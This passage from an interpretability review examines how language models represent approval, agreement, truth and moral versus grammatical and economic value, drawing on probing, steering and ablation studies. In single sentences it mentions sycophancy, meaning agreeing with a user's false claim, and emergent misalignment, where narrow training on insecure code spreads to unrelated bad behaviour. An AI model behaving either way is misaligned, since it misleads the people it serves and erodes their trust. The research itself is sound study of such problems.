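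Jayabahu (2026) calls this problem perfect aliasing. In that paper, *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a model learns a game in which it should tell an ally the true value of a secret bit and a rival the opposite.

The true value and the answer that the game prescribes are identical in conversations with allies, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn either one. In a Gemma-2-9B model that lied to every rival, such a probe had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it had tracked the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, with the letters for the two answers redrawn each time, scored 1.000, though it also had about twice as many training examples. In two other models, the ally-only probe scored 0.815 and 0.969. When two properties coincide in the training data (aliasing), a probe could therefore be measuring either, but this alone doesn't show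 that the Valence-Assent Axis measures the wrong thing.

Lu and colleagues varied the answers, which rules out the crudest explanations. The axis can't be a preference for the letter A, since it also works with M and with numbers. It also can't be a preference for the option mentioned first, because the prompts mention the approving letter first but the approving end of the rating scale last. The results for conclusions that models wrote in their own words are the hardest to explain as preparation of an answer word, since there was no fixed word to prepare.

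The control with neutral words shows that steering does not disturb choices between words in general, but it does not rule out a push towards affirmative answers. Such a push would not affect the choice between "apple" and "banana", but it would favour "correct", "true" and "support", which are all on the list of favourable words. In about a third of the 80 pairs, the unfavourable word is the favourable one with a negating prefix, as in "fair" and "unfair". Pairs like "safe" and "dangerous" are better evidence of valence, because neither word is a natural way to say yes or no.

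Statements that condemn something could show whether steering increases approval or agreement. One of the 30 debatable statements is "Unpaid internships should be banned." If steering made the model view internships more favourably, the model should oppose the ban, but if it made the model more inclined to agree, the model should support it. The average shift towards support suggests that steering increases agreement, but only a few of the statements call for a ban or an abolition, so results for those alone would be better evidence.

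*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another useful control. The researchers added concept vectors to Claude Opus 4.1 while it answered unrelated yes-or-no questions that it would normally answer no to, and it did not answer yes more often. An equivalent control for the Valence-Assent Axis would be a question such as "Is this statement false?", because a model that assents to the statement has to answer no.

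### Reversing the answer

Later experiments used reversed questions of this kind to study other judgments. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained difference-of-means probes on prompts that ask whether a proposed answer is correct. They then applied the probes unchanged to prompts that ask whether the answer is *incorrect*, and to prompts whose instructions make "No" mean correct. Their five main models are all among the eight models Lu and colleagues used.

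At the final layer, the answer format had a large effect. For Qwen2.5-14B on trivia questions, the probe's AUC fell from 0.859 to 0.174 when the question was negated. Jang and colleagues also trained probes on the model's own yes-or-no verdicts, a method closer to Lu and colleagues'. Under negation, that probe's AUC for the same model and questions was 0.085, so it ranked the answers nearly in reverse. Its scores tracked the word "Yes" rather than the judgment. The median AUC across models and datasets was 0.354, which suggests a mixture of the two.

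Halfway through the network, the question's format hardly affected the correctness probe. Averaged over four models, its AUC was 0.786 with the ordinary question, 0.783 with the negated one and 0.781 when "No" meant correct. At 90% of the depth, the AUCs were 0.813, 0.632 and 0.648. Lu and colleagues used layers between 42% and 74% of the depth, so the objection is weak for Llama and Mistral and stronger for most of the Qwen models.

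The effect of steering changed with depth in a similar way. Jang and colleagues measured how far one unit of steering raised the log-odds of the answer meaning "correct". At half depth, the increase was 0.61 when A meant "correct" and 0.49 when B did. If the effect is the sum of one part that follows the meaning and another that follows the letter, those parts are 0.55 and 0.06. At 75% of the depth, the increases were 1.30 and 0.46, which gives 0.88 for the meaning and 0.42 for the letter. By 90%, steering lowered the log-odds of the answer meaning "correct" when that answer was B.

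The answer format might also explain some of the overlap between Lu and colleagues' vectors. Jang and colleagues compared hidden states for the same content under different instructions and found about eight directions that carry most of the difference. At the final layer, these directions contained about half of the correctness probe's squared length. Removing them from the probe raised its average AUC from 0.650 to 0.802 when the question was negated. Removing directions estimated partly from negated correctness questions also raised the AUC of response-safety probes from 0.480 to 0.891, so different tasks share this answer component. If two tasks' directions had half their squared length in a shared answer component and nothing else in common, their cosine would be 0.5, not far below the 0.556 and 0.640 in Qwen2.5-14B.

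That comparison is rough because the answer component is probably smaller at layer 28 than at the final layer. But the table above gives the idea some support. The similarity between the judgment and truth vectors is lowest in Llama, where the axis lies at 42% of the depth, and highest in Qwen2.5-3B, where it lies at 74%. Across the eight models, depth and similarity correlate at about 0.8. The five models with the deepest axes are all Qwen models, so the trend may reflect the model family instead of depth.

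In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a dataset that labels behaviour in particular settings as taboo, normal or expected. They took steering directions from prompts in which the letters A, B and C stood for those labels. Then they reassigned the letters and applied the same directions three quarters of the way through four models. Under all five reassignments, steering raised the intended label's old letter more than its new one. At half depth, it raised the new letter slightly more.

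The same researchers found the opposite with short descriptions of acts labelled bad, ok or good, where steering followed the meaning more than the letter under all five reassignments. They steered at middle layers in that experiment, so the difference may be due to depth as much as to the kind of judgment. Even on the first dataset, Qwen2.5-7B followed meaning more than letters in a broader test that also varied the symbols and the order of the options.

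The reversed-answer experiments make it likely that the Valence-Assent Axis reflects a real judgment, mixed with preparation of the answer, which plays a larger part in deeper layers. Reversing the answers for the original opinion statements would test this directly. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes instead that such directions order hidden states by how probable an answer is, and that steering strengthens answers that were already likely. This fits the axis poorly, because steering along it made models accept claims they had rejected.

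### One verdict from separate representations

If the axis passes those tests, it is a general signal of judgment that would apply to abortion, news headlines and the alphabet. Lu and colleagues report that steering had similar effects on statements they had not used to build the axis, including statements on ten other topics. But a model could have a common signal at the moment of judgment and still use separate representations before it. For example, it could assess a tax by its effects and a claim about the alphabet by the order of the letters, then convert both assessments into a tendency to accept or reject.

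*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, when answering multiple-choice questions, select the winning option soon after processing the list and connect it to a letter only at the answer prompt. An axis taken from the last token could likewise miss much of the earlier processing.

Asking a model for a verdict also changes what a probe finds. Jang and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a proposed answer was correct. Probes trained before any question about correctness had an average AUC of 0.741. The same probes reached only 0.730 just before the model gave its verdict, whereas probes trained at that point reached 0.818. By then, the model had gained information about correctness and had encoded at least part of it along other directions. Poulis and colleagues found that asking for a verdict can turn a truth direction almost perpendicular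 to the original. Punctuation does not explain this change, since ending the prompt with a full stop instead of a colon made almost no difference.

Lu and colleagues' alphabet axis may therefore be quite different from a truth direction in a model that is only reading. They expect their axis to have little influence on direct calculation, such as 3 + 8, where the model takes no position. That would fit Ying and colleagues' result that their general truth direction had very little effect on questions that required the model to recall a fact.

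A model can also express approval without agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes agreeing with a user's false claim from praising the user, and argues that the two are causally separate. A model can tell someone "You are fantastic" and still correct their arithmetic. This shows that a single axis cannot account for everything favourable that a model writes. It does not refute a shared axis for approval and agreement, because praising a person differs from approving of their claim.

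## Moral, grammatical and economic value confused with one another

Donating a kidney has moral value, a well-formed sentence has grammatical value, and an expensive watch has economic value. A model could judge every topic on one general scale of good and bad and still confuse these kinds of value. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tests whether models keep the three apart, and calls the failure to do so value entanglement.

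### Seventeen acts in eight versions

Cho and colleagues described 17 acts in the first person (seven good, three neutral and seven bad). They wrote each description with four levels of grammatical error, which gave 68 sentences. For a second set of 68, they kept the grammar correct and added an irrelevant object from one of four price levels. For example, a sentence about a donor also mentions a watch on the nurse's wrist.

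| Level | Grammar set | Watch in the price set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life. | Casio F-91W ($25) |
| 2 | I donate my kidney to save a stranger's life. | Seiko Presage Cocktail Time ($450) |
| 3 | I donating my kidney save a stranger's life. | Omega Speedmaster Moonwatch ($7,500) |
| 4 | I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes. | Patek Philippe Calatrava 5227R (top price level) |

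Every act appears at every level of error or price, so an act's morality does not predict the errors in the sentence or the price of the object. One group of 67 native English speakers rated the grammar set for morality and another 67 rated it for grammar, both from −10 to 10. The two sets of ratings correlated at only .05. The flawless sentence about selling counterfeit cancer medicine got 8.21 for grammar and −8.14 for morality, while the most garbled kidney sentence got −7.00 for grammar and 8.66 for morality.

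A few of the sentences meant to be ungrammatical, such as "I donate my kidney" and "I sell counterfeit cancer medication", are correct in the present tense. This does little harm, because human ratings provide the standard for grammar and the mistake affects good and bad acts alike.

### Moral value distorts the other ratings

The models rated the same sentences on the same scale. Qwen2.5 7B gave "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" −3.77 for grammar, although the sentence is grammatical. It gave 9.29 to an ungrammatical sentence about using "my retirement saving" to fund clean water.

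Across the grammar set, the correlation between morality and grammar ratings was .58 for GPT-3.5, .46 for Qwen2.5 7B, .40 for Gemma 3 27B and .33 for Gemma-2 9B. The correlations for Mistral-Small 24B (.17), GPT-4o mini (.12), Gemini 2.0 (.08) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (.07) did not differ significantly from people's. The next table compares the models' grammar and price ratings with the correct standard for each and with morality.

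| Model | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and morality | Price ratings and real prices | Price ratings and morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .70 | .56 | .31 | .46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | .74 | .43 | .24 | .73 |
| Gemma-2 9B | .48 | .37 | .26 | .37 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | .88 | .15 | .37 | .25 |
| GPT-4o mini | .96 | .12 | .48 | .00 |
| Gemini 2.0 | .93 | .07 | .41 | −.04 |

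A bad act made the models rate a sentence as less grammatical and a watch as cheaper, but neither bad grammar nor a cheap watch made them rate an act as worse. All six models' moral ratings correlated at .91 or more with people's, but at no more than .06 with grammar and .13 with price.

Price ratings were poor in every model, and morality is only part of the reason. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings correlated with real prices at .78 when it rated the objects on their own, but at only .24 when the objects appeared in sentences. GPT-4o mini's price ratings were unrelated to morality, yet their correlation with real prices was still only .48 in sentences. The prompt may have contributed, since its instruction is to rate "the sentence" by the value of the purchasable good in it, and some of the acts themselves involve money or property.

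### Why size does not predict the confusion

Cho and colleagues found that a model's size does not predict how strongly it confuses moral, grammatical and economic value. Gemma 3 27B confused morality with grammar more than Gemma-2 9B did, and far more than the similarly sized Mistral-Small 24B.

Their appendix gives F statistics for many newer models. An F statistic compares the variation a factor explains with the unexplained variation. Every moral level contains the four price levels in equal numbers, so these statistics are enough to calculate the share of variance in a model's ratings that each factor explains.

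| Model | Grammar ratings: share from morality | Price ratings: share from morality | Price ratings: share from price level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 15% | 75% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 1% | 26% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1% | 1% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2% | 7% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 1% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1% | 0% | 62% |

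OLMo 3.1 32B's price ratings almost entirely reflect moral value, even though the model is more than four times the size of Qwen2.5 7B. Within the GPT and Gemini families, however, morality substantially affects price ratings only in each family's smallest model. Size may therefore matter among models with similar training, but less than training does when models are trained differently.

The confusion may not come from a lack of capacity. Qwen2.5 7B can price a watch fairly well when the prompt describes only the watch, but when the prompt also mentions a kidney donation, the model fails to disregard the donation when asked about the watch. Post-training could teach a model of any size to answer by the requested criterion. Cho and colleagues suspect that post-training may also teach models to treat different kinds of good as one, because human raters typically choose the better of two responses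 without saying in what way it is better.

### Three directions and their readings

Cho and colleagues looked for the confusion inside the models by computing a direction for each kind of value. Each direction was a difference of means between last-token hidden states, taken over 48 pairs of texts. One moral pair contrasts smuggling clean water into a war zone with detonating a nuclear device to cause a tsunami. A grammatical pair contrasts "I go to the store everyday" with "I goes to the store everyday", and an economic pair contrasts a Fabergé egg with a plastic Easter egg. None of these texts appear in the crossed sets. They validated the directions on further material, including 464 moral scenarios with human ratings from earlier studies, a grammar-correction dataset and a separate list of objects.

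They then projected the 68 sentences of the grammar set onto the moral and grammatical directions. In Qwen2.5 7B, the two readings correlated most strongly at layer 21, at .75. The asymmetry appeared here too. At that layer, the moral reading depended on the act, with no detectable effect of the errors, while the grammatical reading depended on both, but more on the act.

Of the three models, Qwen2.5 7B provides the most reliable evidence for this result. For Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Small 24B, two appendix tables contradict each other about whether the grammatical direction responds to errors at all. If it doesn't, it can't be used to show that these models confuse grammar with morality.

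The economic direction is harder to interpret. In Qwen2.5 7B, its readings correlated with the moral readings at .37 in an early layer but at −.80 in layer 17. If the model took its price ratings directly from the layer 17 reading, it would rate objects near bad acts as more expensive, but it rates them as less expensive. Later layers must use this direction less directly, or take the price from elsewhere.

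Cho and colleagues also found correlated readings in base models, which have had no post-training, and conclude that pre-training alone can produce entanglement. In Qwen2.5 7B, the base and chat versions did not differ significantly at the layers compared. In Mistral-Small 24B, the correlation between moral and grammatical readings differed by 1.07 between the two versions at one layer, and the correlation between moral and economic readings differed by 1.31 at another. Since correlations lie between −1 and 1, a difference above 1 means the two versions' correlations had opposite signs, so post-training can reverse the relationship between these readings.

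The weights of the closed models are not public, so the researchers used embedding models from OpenAI and Google, which convert a text into a single vector. They built each direction by taking the vectors for short phrases such as "ethical" or "well written" and subtracting the vectors for their opposites. In OpenAI's embedding model, the moral and grammatical directions correlated at .58, whereas a control direction for physical movement correlated with each at .04. Readings on the grammatical direction correlated at .68 with human ratings of morality but only .14 with human ratings of grammar. GPT-4o mini shows almost none of this confusion in its answers, and Cho and colleagues suggest that its internal representations may still contain it. That is possible, but the embedding model is a separate network, and the phrases used to build the two directions all express praise or criticism.

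### Removing and reversing the moral direction

A correlation between readings does not establish that moral content causes the bad grammar ratings. Cho and colleagues tested for this with ablation, which *Amnesic Probing* (2020) made into a general method for finding out whether a model uses a property. They intervened along their moral direction, at every token in one layer at a time. If v is the unit vector for the direction, they replaced each hidden state h with

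h − α(h · v)v.

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary ablation, which makes the moral reading of every text zero. Setting α = 2, which Cho and colleagues call double ablation, reverses the sign of the reading, so 5 becomes −5 and −3 becomes 3. The rest of the hidden state stays the same.

Reversing a direction is a stronger intervention than ablating it because it moves each hidden state twice as far and makes the information misleading instead of just removing it. After ordinary ablation, a model can often use other directions that carry the same property, as Gemma may have done in Gilg and colleagues' experiment on task choices. After reversal, the misleading signal conflicts with those other directions.

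Reversal also allows a more specific prediction about behaviour. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, used reversal on BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb should be "is", to agree with "skater". Changing the representation so that the gap is wrongly treated as part of the clause "the officers love" should make the model lean towards "are". The change had this effect in the middle layers, though all the layers contained information about whether a word was in a relative clause.

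In Qwen2.5 7B, ablating the moral direction in the middle layers reduced the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from .92 to .68 on the separate scenarios, so the model uses this direction for moral judgment. In the same layers, both ablating and reversing the direction brought its grammar ratings closer to people's. The correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from .20 to .55 in the best layer, slightly above GPT-4o mini's .48. The other two open models showed the same pattern. As a control, Cho and colleagues had the models rate animal sizes, and counted a change as significant only if it exceeded the change on that task.

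Ablating the grammatical direction worsened Qwen2.5 7B's grammar ratings and, in some layers, slightly improved its moral ratings. Ablating the economic direction had no consistent effect on price ratings, possibly because those ratings were already so poor.

The paper says that ablation "repaired" the confusion. This describes removal well, but reversal may work differently. Suppose that a model's grammar rating is

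G + (a + b)M,

where G depends on the errors, M is the moral value of the act, a is the influence of morality through the moral direction and b is its influence through other directions. Removal leaves G + bM, and reversal leaves G + (b − a)M. If the moral direction carried all of the influence, b would be zero and reversal would leave G − aM. The model would then rate bad acts as too grammatical by as much as it had rated them too ungrammatical, and its ratings would match people's no better than before.

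Reversal improved the ratings, so under this simple model some of the moral influence must come through other directions. If G and M are uncorrelated with equal variance, and a and b are both 0.4, the rating's correlation with G is 0.78 without intervention, 0.93 after removal and 1 after reversal. The correlation reaches 1 because the reversed influence exactly cancels the influence through other directions. A perfect result could therefore come from two errors that offset each other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives a related warning that removal can leave traces of the target property or disturb other properties.

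### Is it morality or rarity?

Rarity, rather than a confusion of values, could explain the grammar results. People rarely write about abandoning children at rest stops, so a model may assign such sentences low probability. If it treats improbable text as ungrammatical, it will rate sentences about bad acts as less grammatical because they are unusual.

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model might make this mistake. The probability of a sentence depends on how likely people are to express its message and on whether it is grammatical, so a grammatical sentence with an unusual message can be less probable than an ungrammatical one. GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

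Cho and colleagues controlled for perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text's tokens are, on average, according to a model. They calculated partial correlations, which estimate how strongly moral and grammatical value would still be related if perplexity were held constant. The paper reports one of these as .0491 with p < .001, which cannot be right. With 68 sentences and one control variable, a correlation of .0491 would have a p-value of about .7, and p < .001 would require a correlation of at least about .39. The intended figure is almost certainly .491, since the paper's other correlations imply a value of about .47. If so, perplexity explains little of the confusion between moral and grammatical value.

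The price ratings are also difficult to explain by rarity. Expensive objects often have more unusual names, such as "Patek Philippe Calatrava 5227R", so a model that confused rarity with price should rate objects near unusual acts as more expensive. If the bad acts are the unusual ones, the models did the opposite. Rarity could produce a steady rise from bad acts to good ones only if the good acts were more common, but good acts such as pulling children from burning buildings are rare.

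The objection applies more strongly to the ablation results. Many of the bad acts used to derive the moral direction are outlandish, including one in which a swarm of nanobots eats a city's synthetic materials. The good acts are heroic, but an ordinary person could do most of them. The direction may therefore represent some rarity or implausibility as well as morality, and ablating it would remove both. Pairs of common bad acts and rare good ones would give a cleaner direction.

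Alternatively, the models may encode the grammar correctly but misinterpret the question. Hu and colleagues point out that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical underestimates its grammatical knowledge, because the answer also depends on how the model interprets the word "grammatical". A model that interprets the question as "Is this a good sentence?" might rate a grammatical sentence lower because its content is repellent. It would still be confusing moral with grammatical value, but in interpreting a word rather than in analysing a sentence. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the correct and incorrect versions of the sentence about each act would measure its grammatical knowledge without relying on its interpretation of a question.

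### Transfer between topics and transfer between kinds of good

Transfer to unseen topics is ambiguous evidence for a general evaluative direction, because a new topic can also bring a new kind of value. Testing a film probe on thefts, for example, replaces artistic value with moral value. If the probe still works, the model may have a useful general representation of good and bad, or it may fail to distinguish the two kinds of value. A researcher who wants to find a model's moral values needs a probe that transfers from theft to fraud but is unaffected by spelling mistakes. Checking that spelling has no effect requires texts that are good in one way and bad in another, which most datasets of reviews or moral scenarios do not include.

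The entanglement might come from a shared evaluative component, like the spillover between word scales. If so, bad grammar should also lower moral ratings, but it did not. The acts ranged from saving a child to planning a massacre, and these large moral differences may have hidden any effect of a few misplaced plurals. Testing milder acts would show whether grammar can affect moral ratings.

Cho and colleagues suggest that entanglement may help explain emergent misalignment, though they have not tested this. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. If several kinds of good share a representation, changing one could change the others.

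They also did not test whether grammatical errors affect a model's price estimates. If models have one general scale of good and bad, errors in a sentence about a watch should lower the estimated price, even when the sentence describes nothing moral or immoral. If only moral value affects other judgments, the errors should not change the estimate.

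## Moral verdicts and other verdicts on conduct

When a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong", some of its internal components push it towards that answer. A component might respond to the prompt's moral content, to the need to judge conduct, whether by a moral standard or another, or only to the word "morally". It is hard to tell which, because all three are present in the prompt.

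Liga and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations. A component that responds to moral content should matter more for a theft than for a rude remark. A component used in every judgment of conduct should matter equally for both. One that responds to the word "morally" should stop mattering when that word is removed. They tested seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, each before and after instruction tuning, for a total of 14 models.

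### Pairs that differ by one standard

The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, so that one version is better than the other by a particular standard.

| Standard | Example phrase | Better version | Worse version | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | ___ a crying child at the playground | Comforting | Mocking | 80 |
| Prudence | ___ the tent before the first camping trip | Inspecting | Forgetting | 37 |
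| Etiquette | ___ the host when you arrive at a party | Greeting | Avoiding | 22 |
| Aesthetics | ___ the hedges in front of a historic mansion | Trimming | Hacking | 24 |
| Evidence | ___ a surprising statistic before citing it | Verifying | Trusting | 24 |
| None (descriptive) | The harvest after a season of ___ | steady rain | severe drought | 40 |

Five annotators, who did not know the intended categories, rated 242 pairs. They chose the better version, said whether the pair judged anyone's conduct, and rated from 0 to 3 how much each of five standards mattered: morality, prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence. A pair stayed in the study if at least four annotators agreed with both the intended better version and the intended kind of standard, and 227 pairs passed. The average morality rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the other pairs.

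Each phrase appeared in two main prompts, one ending in "is morally" and the other in "is". Both began with two example sentences, in which a sunny day at the beach is good and a flat tyre is bad. The score for a phrase is the total probability of 14 favourable next words, such as "acceptable" and "good", minus that of 14 unfavourable ones. The model's preference on a pair is the better version's score minus the worse version's.

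To measure what an attention head contributes, the researchers patched its output from the run on the better version into the run on the worse one. The resulting change in the score is the head's effect, e. For head h on pair i they converted it to a share,

shareᵢₕ = |eᵢₕ| / Σₖ |eᵢₖ|,

where the sum runs over all the heads in the model.

Comparing moral pairs only with neutral text can make nearly any head appear to specialise in morality. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on an earlier set of moral pairs than on descriptive controls. Averaged over all heads, the effects were 2.25 times as large. But the controls ended in phrases like "is typically" and had their own answer words, such as "warm" and "cold". When the researchers compared the moral pairs with pairs about other norms, using the same ending and answer words, the ratio fell to 1.03.

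### The same attention heads for every norm

For each model, Liga and colleagues selected the ten heads whose effects on the earlier moral pairs most exceeded their effects on the descriptive controls. They then measured these heads' combined share on the new pairs. With "morally" in the prompt, the share on moral pairs was 1.00 times the share on pairs about other norms (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, it was 0.90 times (0.84 to 0.96). Both intervals fall within 0.8 to 1.25, the range the researchers had decided in advance would mean no meaningful specialisation in moral content.

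This is strong evidence against specialised moral heads, because the heads were chosen for their large effects on moral pairs, which should, if anything, have raised the ratio. The heads also do not depend on the cue word, since without it they still had four to five times the share of ten random heads. With "is morally" but no example sentences, the ratio was 1.12, a slight lean towards morality. However, "is socially" gave 1.08, so moral wording explains little of that lean.

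The researchers also removed the ten heads by replacing their outputs with averages over all prompts. The table gives the median loss across models, with preferences measured as log-odds. The last column counts the models in which removing the ten heads did more damage to moral preferences than removing any of 20 random sets of ten.

| Prompt | Moral preference lost | Other-norm preference lost | Moral preference lost, random heads | Models (of 14) |
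|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then "is morally" | 28% | 34% | 2% | 11 |
| Examples, then "is" | 26% | 30% | 2% | 9 |
| "is" alone | 24% | 22% | 3% | 13 |
| "is socially" | 37% | 35% | 4% | 14 |
| Question: good or bad? | 30% | 35% | 3% | 11 |
| Choice between options A and B | 24% | 21% | 5% | 6 |

In the last row, neither the prompt nor the answer contains an evaluative word. The prompt gives both versions as options, and the model answers with a letter. The ten heads clearly stood out in fewer than half of the models, so in the others they may do more to express a judgment in words like "good" than to form it.

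The heads also matter for text that the researchers did not write. They took 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark that labels conduct as acceptable ("I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people") or unacceptable ("I smothered the crying baby in my arms"). Removing the ten heads reduced the score difference between the two classes by a median of 37 to 39%, depending on the prompt, compared with 1 to 3% for random heads. The models still ranked the scenarios fairly well, with the median AUC falling from 0.90 to 0.86 in one prompt and by similar amounts in the other two. The heads therefore seem to strengthen verdicts more than they determine them. Every ETHICS scenario is moral, so this test cannot show whether the heads also serve other norms.

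### Good and bad luck

The heads seem to be used in judging good and bad events as well as conduct by any standard. The 58 additional pairs describe events in which nobody does anything right or wrong, such as winning or losing a village raffle, or getting through the winter with or without a cold. Without the cue word, the ten heads had the same share on these pairs as on the pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence (ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.92 to 1.09). With "morally" in the prompt, their share was about 11% larger on the pairs about conduct.

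The heads had a smaller share on phrases about things, such as the harvest. Without the cue, their share on the pairs about people's luck was 1.22 times as large. Liga and colleagues describe this as a difference between people and things, but it may only be a difference in grammar. The phrases about things are all noun phrases built on one template, while the phrases about luck use the same four templates as the phrases about conduct. Even on phrases about things, the heads had about four times the share of random heads, so they seem to take part in evaluation of any kind, not only of conduct. The labels of the pairs about luck are less certain than the others because they were checked by language models, not by the annotators.

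### One direction that moves every verdict

Two kinds of verdict can use the same heads without sharing a representation, since one head can write moral verdicts along one direction and verdicts on manners along another. Liga and colleagues tested for a shared direction by steering. They computed a stance direction from half of the pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence, taking the difference between the mean activations for the better and worse versions three quarters of the way through each network. They then added this direction at the last token of prompts from the other half.

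The direction was derived without any moral phrases, but adding it made the models' verdicts on moral phrases more favourable. It had the same effect on phrases about the other norms and on descriptive phrases, in all 14 models, with and without the cue word. The increase was 40% to 240% of the usual difference between a better and a worse version.

The researchers also computed one direction from the moral pairs alone and another from the other norms alone. The cosine between them ranged from 0.72 to 0.94 across models. In the mixed arrangement, the shared component would account for 72 to 94% of each direction's squared length. A researcher who wanted to read moral verdicts from one of these models could therefore train on the other norms, such as those for camping trips and party manners, with little loss.

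As with the Valence-Assent Axis, some of the overlap may come from the model preparing its answer, because approval always leads to the same set of words. Researchers could test how much of the stance direction remains by using prompts in which an unfavourable word expresses approval, such as asking whether it would be wrong to *forbid* an act.

If the direction does represent evaluation, it could be one route by which moral value distorts a model's ratings of grammar and price, but it would not explain why the distortion runs only one way.

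### The models also represent which standard applies

Models that judge a theft and a rude remark by the same route can still distinguish the standards that apply to them. Liga and colleagues gave the models five examples that introduced the possible answers, then phrases followed by "is a matter of". In 81 to 92% of cases, the models gave the annotators' chosen standard the highest probability among the words for the five standards, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The errors were understandable, such as confusing etiquette with aesthetics.

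Vocabulary alone might explain this success, because moral phrases tend to mention different things from phrases about manners. To control for this, the researchers wrote 23 sets of twins, which describe the same situation but differ in who bears the consequences. "Driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt" is a moral matter, while the same phrase with "your own seatbelt" is mainly a matter of prudence. A classifier trained on the hidden states for the main pairs picked out the moral twin 90% of the time. The models therefore represent the standard itself to some extent, not just the topics that usually accompany it.

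The models also represent this information when the prompt does not ask for it. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words a model is likely to produce from a hidden state partway through the network by treating the remaining layers as a linear function. Even when the prompt asked only for a good or bad word, the lens's probability for words like "morality" and "ethics" separated moral pairs from other norms with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99 at the best layer.

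The lens also gives a direction for the moral words. Removing this category direction, or swapping it for another standard's direction, weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models. Verdicts based on other norms weakened by about half as much or not at all, and descriptive verdicts hardly changed. Information about the standard therefore contributes a little to the verdict. The contribution could be larger, since other directions may carry the same information.

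A classifier given only the output of the ten heads could identify which of the five standards a pair had been written for in 83% of cases. But it did equally well with the output of ten random heads, so information about the standard seems to be spread widely through the network.

The models' verdicts on the twins suggest that the standard can affect the verdict. In 11 of the 28 combinations of model and prompt, the model distinguished the better and worse versions more sharply when other people bore the consequences than when the agent did, and the difference was not reliably reversed in any of the 28. However, the twins also differ in who could be hurt, and a model might simply rate harm to a child as worse than harm to the driver.

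### Features that detect the word "morally"

Many interpretability studies look for concepts with sparse autoencoders. Each autoencoder learns a list of directions, called a dictionary, and each direction in it is called a feature. Liga and colleagues searched 14 dictionaries for seven of their models. In each dictionary, they found between 37 and 222 features that separated moral from neutral prompts. By the usual criterion, these would be moral features.

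Most of the features respond to the cue word "morally". "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" makes little sense, but it activated the features almost as strongly as a moral phrase did. Across the dictionaries, average activation on descriptive phrases was 70 to 99% of the level on moral ones when both ended in "is morally". When moral phrases ended in "is" alone, activation fell to 1 to 33% of its level with "morally".

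The features also respond only when the word comes at the end of the prompt, where the researchers measured them. When a prompt opened with "Morally speaking" and ended in "is", the features were hardly more active than without any cue. Prompts ending in "ethically" produced about four fifths as much activation as those ending in "morally", while "socially" produced about half as much and "logically" about a third.

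A second search found features that separate moral pairs from other norms rather than from neutral text. Without the cue, removing these features weakened moral preferences by 5 to 10% in four of ten dictionaries and had little effect in the others. Removing the category direction had a similar effect. However, these dictionaries capture little of what changes between the better and worse versions of a pair, so they could easily miss a larger moral component. The lack of a strong moral feature in them is therefore weak evidence that the models lack one.

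### Six directions for moral salience

Other studies from 2026 report several distinct moral directions. Given what those directions separate, these findings are compatible with one direction for every verdict.

Reblitz-Richardson found six probe directions, each of which separates moral text from neutral text. The average cosine between them is 0.26, compared with 0.013 for matched non-moral concepts. A category such as care and harm covers both kindness and cruelty, and its probe has to put both on the moral side. A high reading therefore shows that the text involves care or harm, but not whether the act is kind or cruel. The directions measure moral salience, and the cosines between them do not show how the model represents approval.

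The training sentences may still have introduced some disapproval. If most of them describe wrongdoing, every direction will run partly from neutral to bad, which would contribute to the 0.26. One of the six non-moral probes detected sentiment, and its angle to the moral directions would give a first indication of how much sentiment those directions contain.

The pattern is fairly stable across models. The average cosine was 0.19 to 0.24 across the layers of OLMo-2 7B and 0.22 to 0.29 in OLMoE, a model that routes each token through a few specialised subnetworks. In OLMo-2 1B, it rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then fell to 0.29 by step 36,000. The model therefore learns the shared component early in training. But the component's measured size depends on the method. In the first layer, the average cosine was 0.41 using a difference of means and 0.22 using probe weights.

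The choice of dataset matters even more. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the directions in OLMo-2 7B from 30 published vignettes, five for each category, and compared them with the originals. The two directions for the same category had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21, while directions for different categories within the original dataset, computed with the same method, averaged 0.41. Two directions had more in common if they came from the same dataset than if they concerned the same moral category. Reblitz-Richardson takes the six same-category cosines as modest support because all are positive. Five vignettes give a noisy estimate, which lowers the cosines, but much of each direction may reflect how the sentences in one dataset were written.

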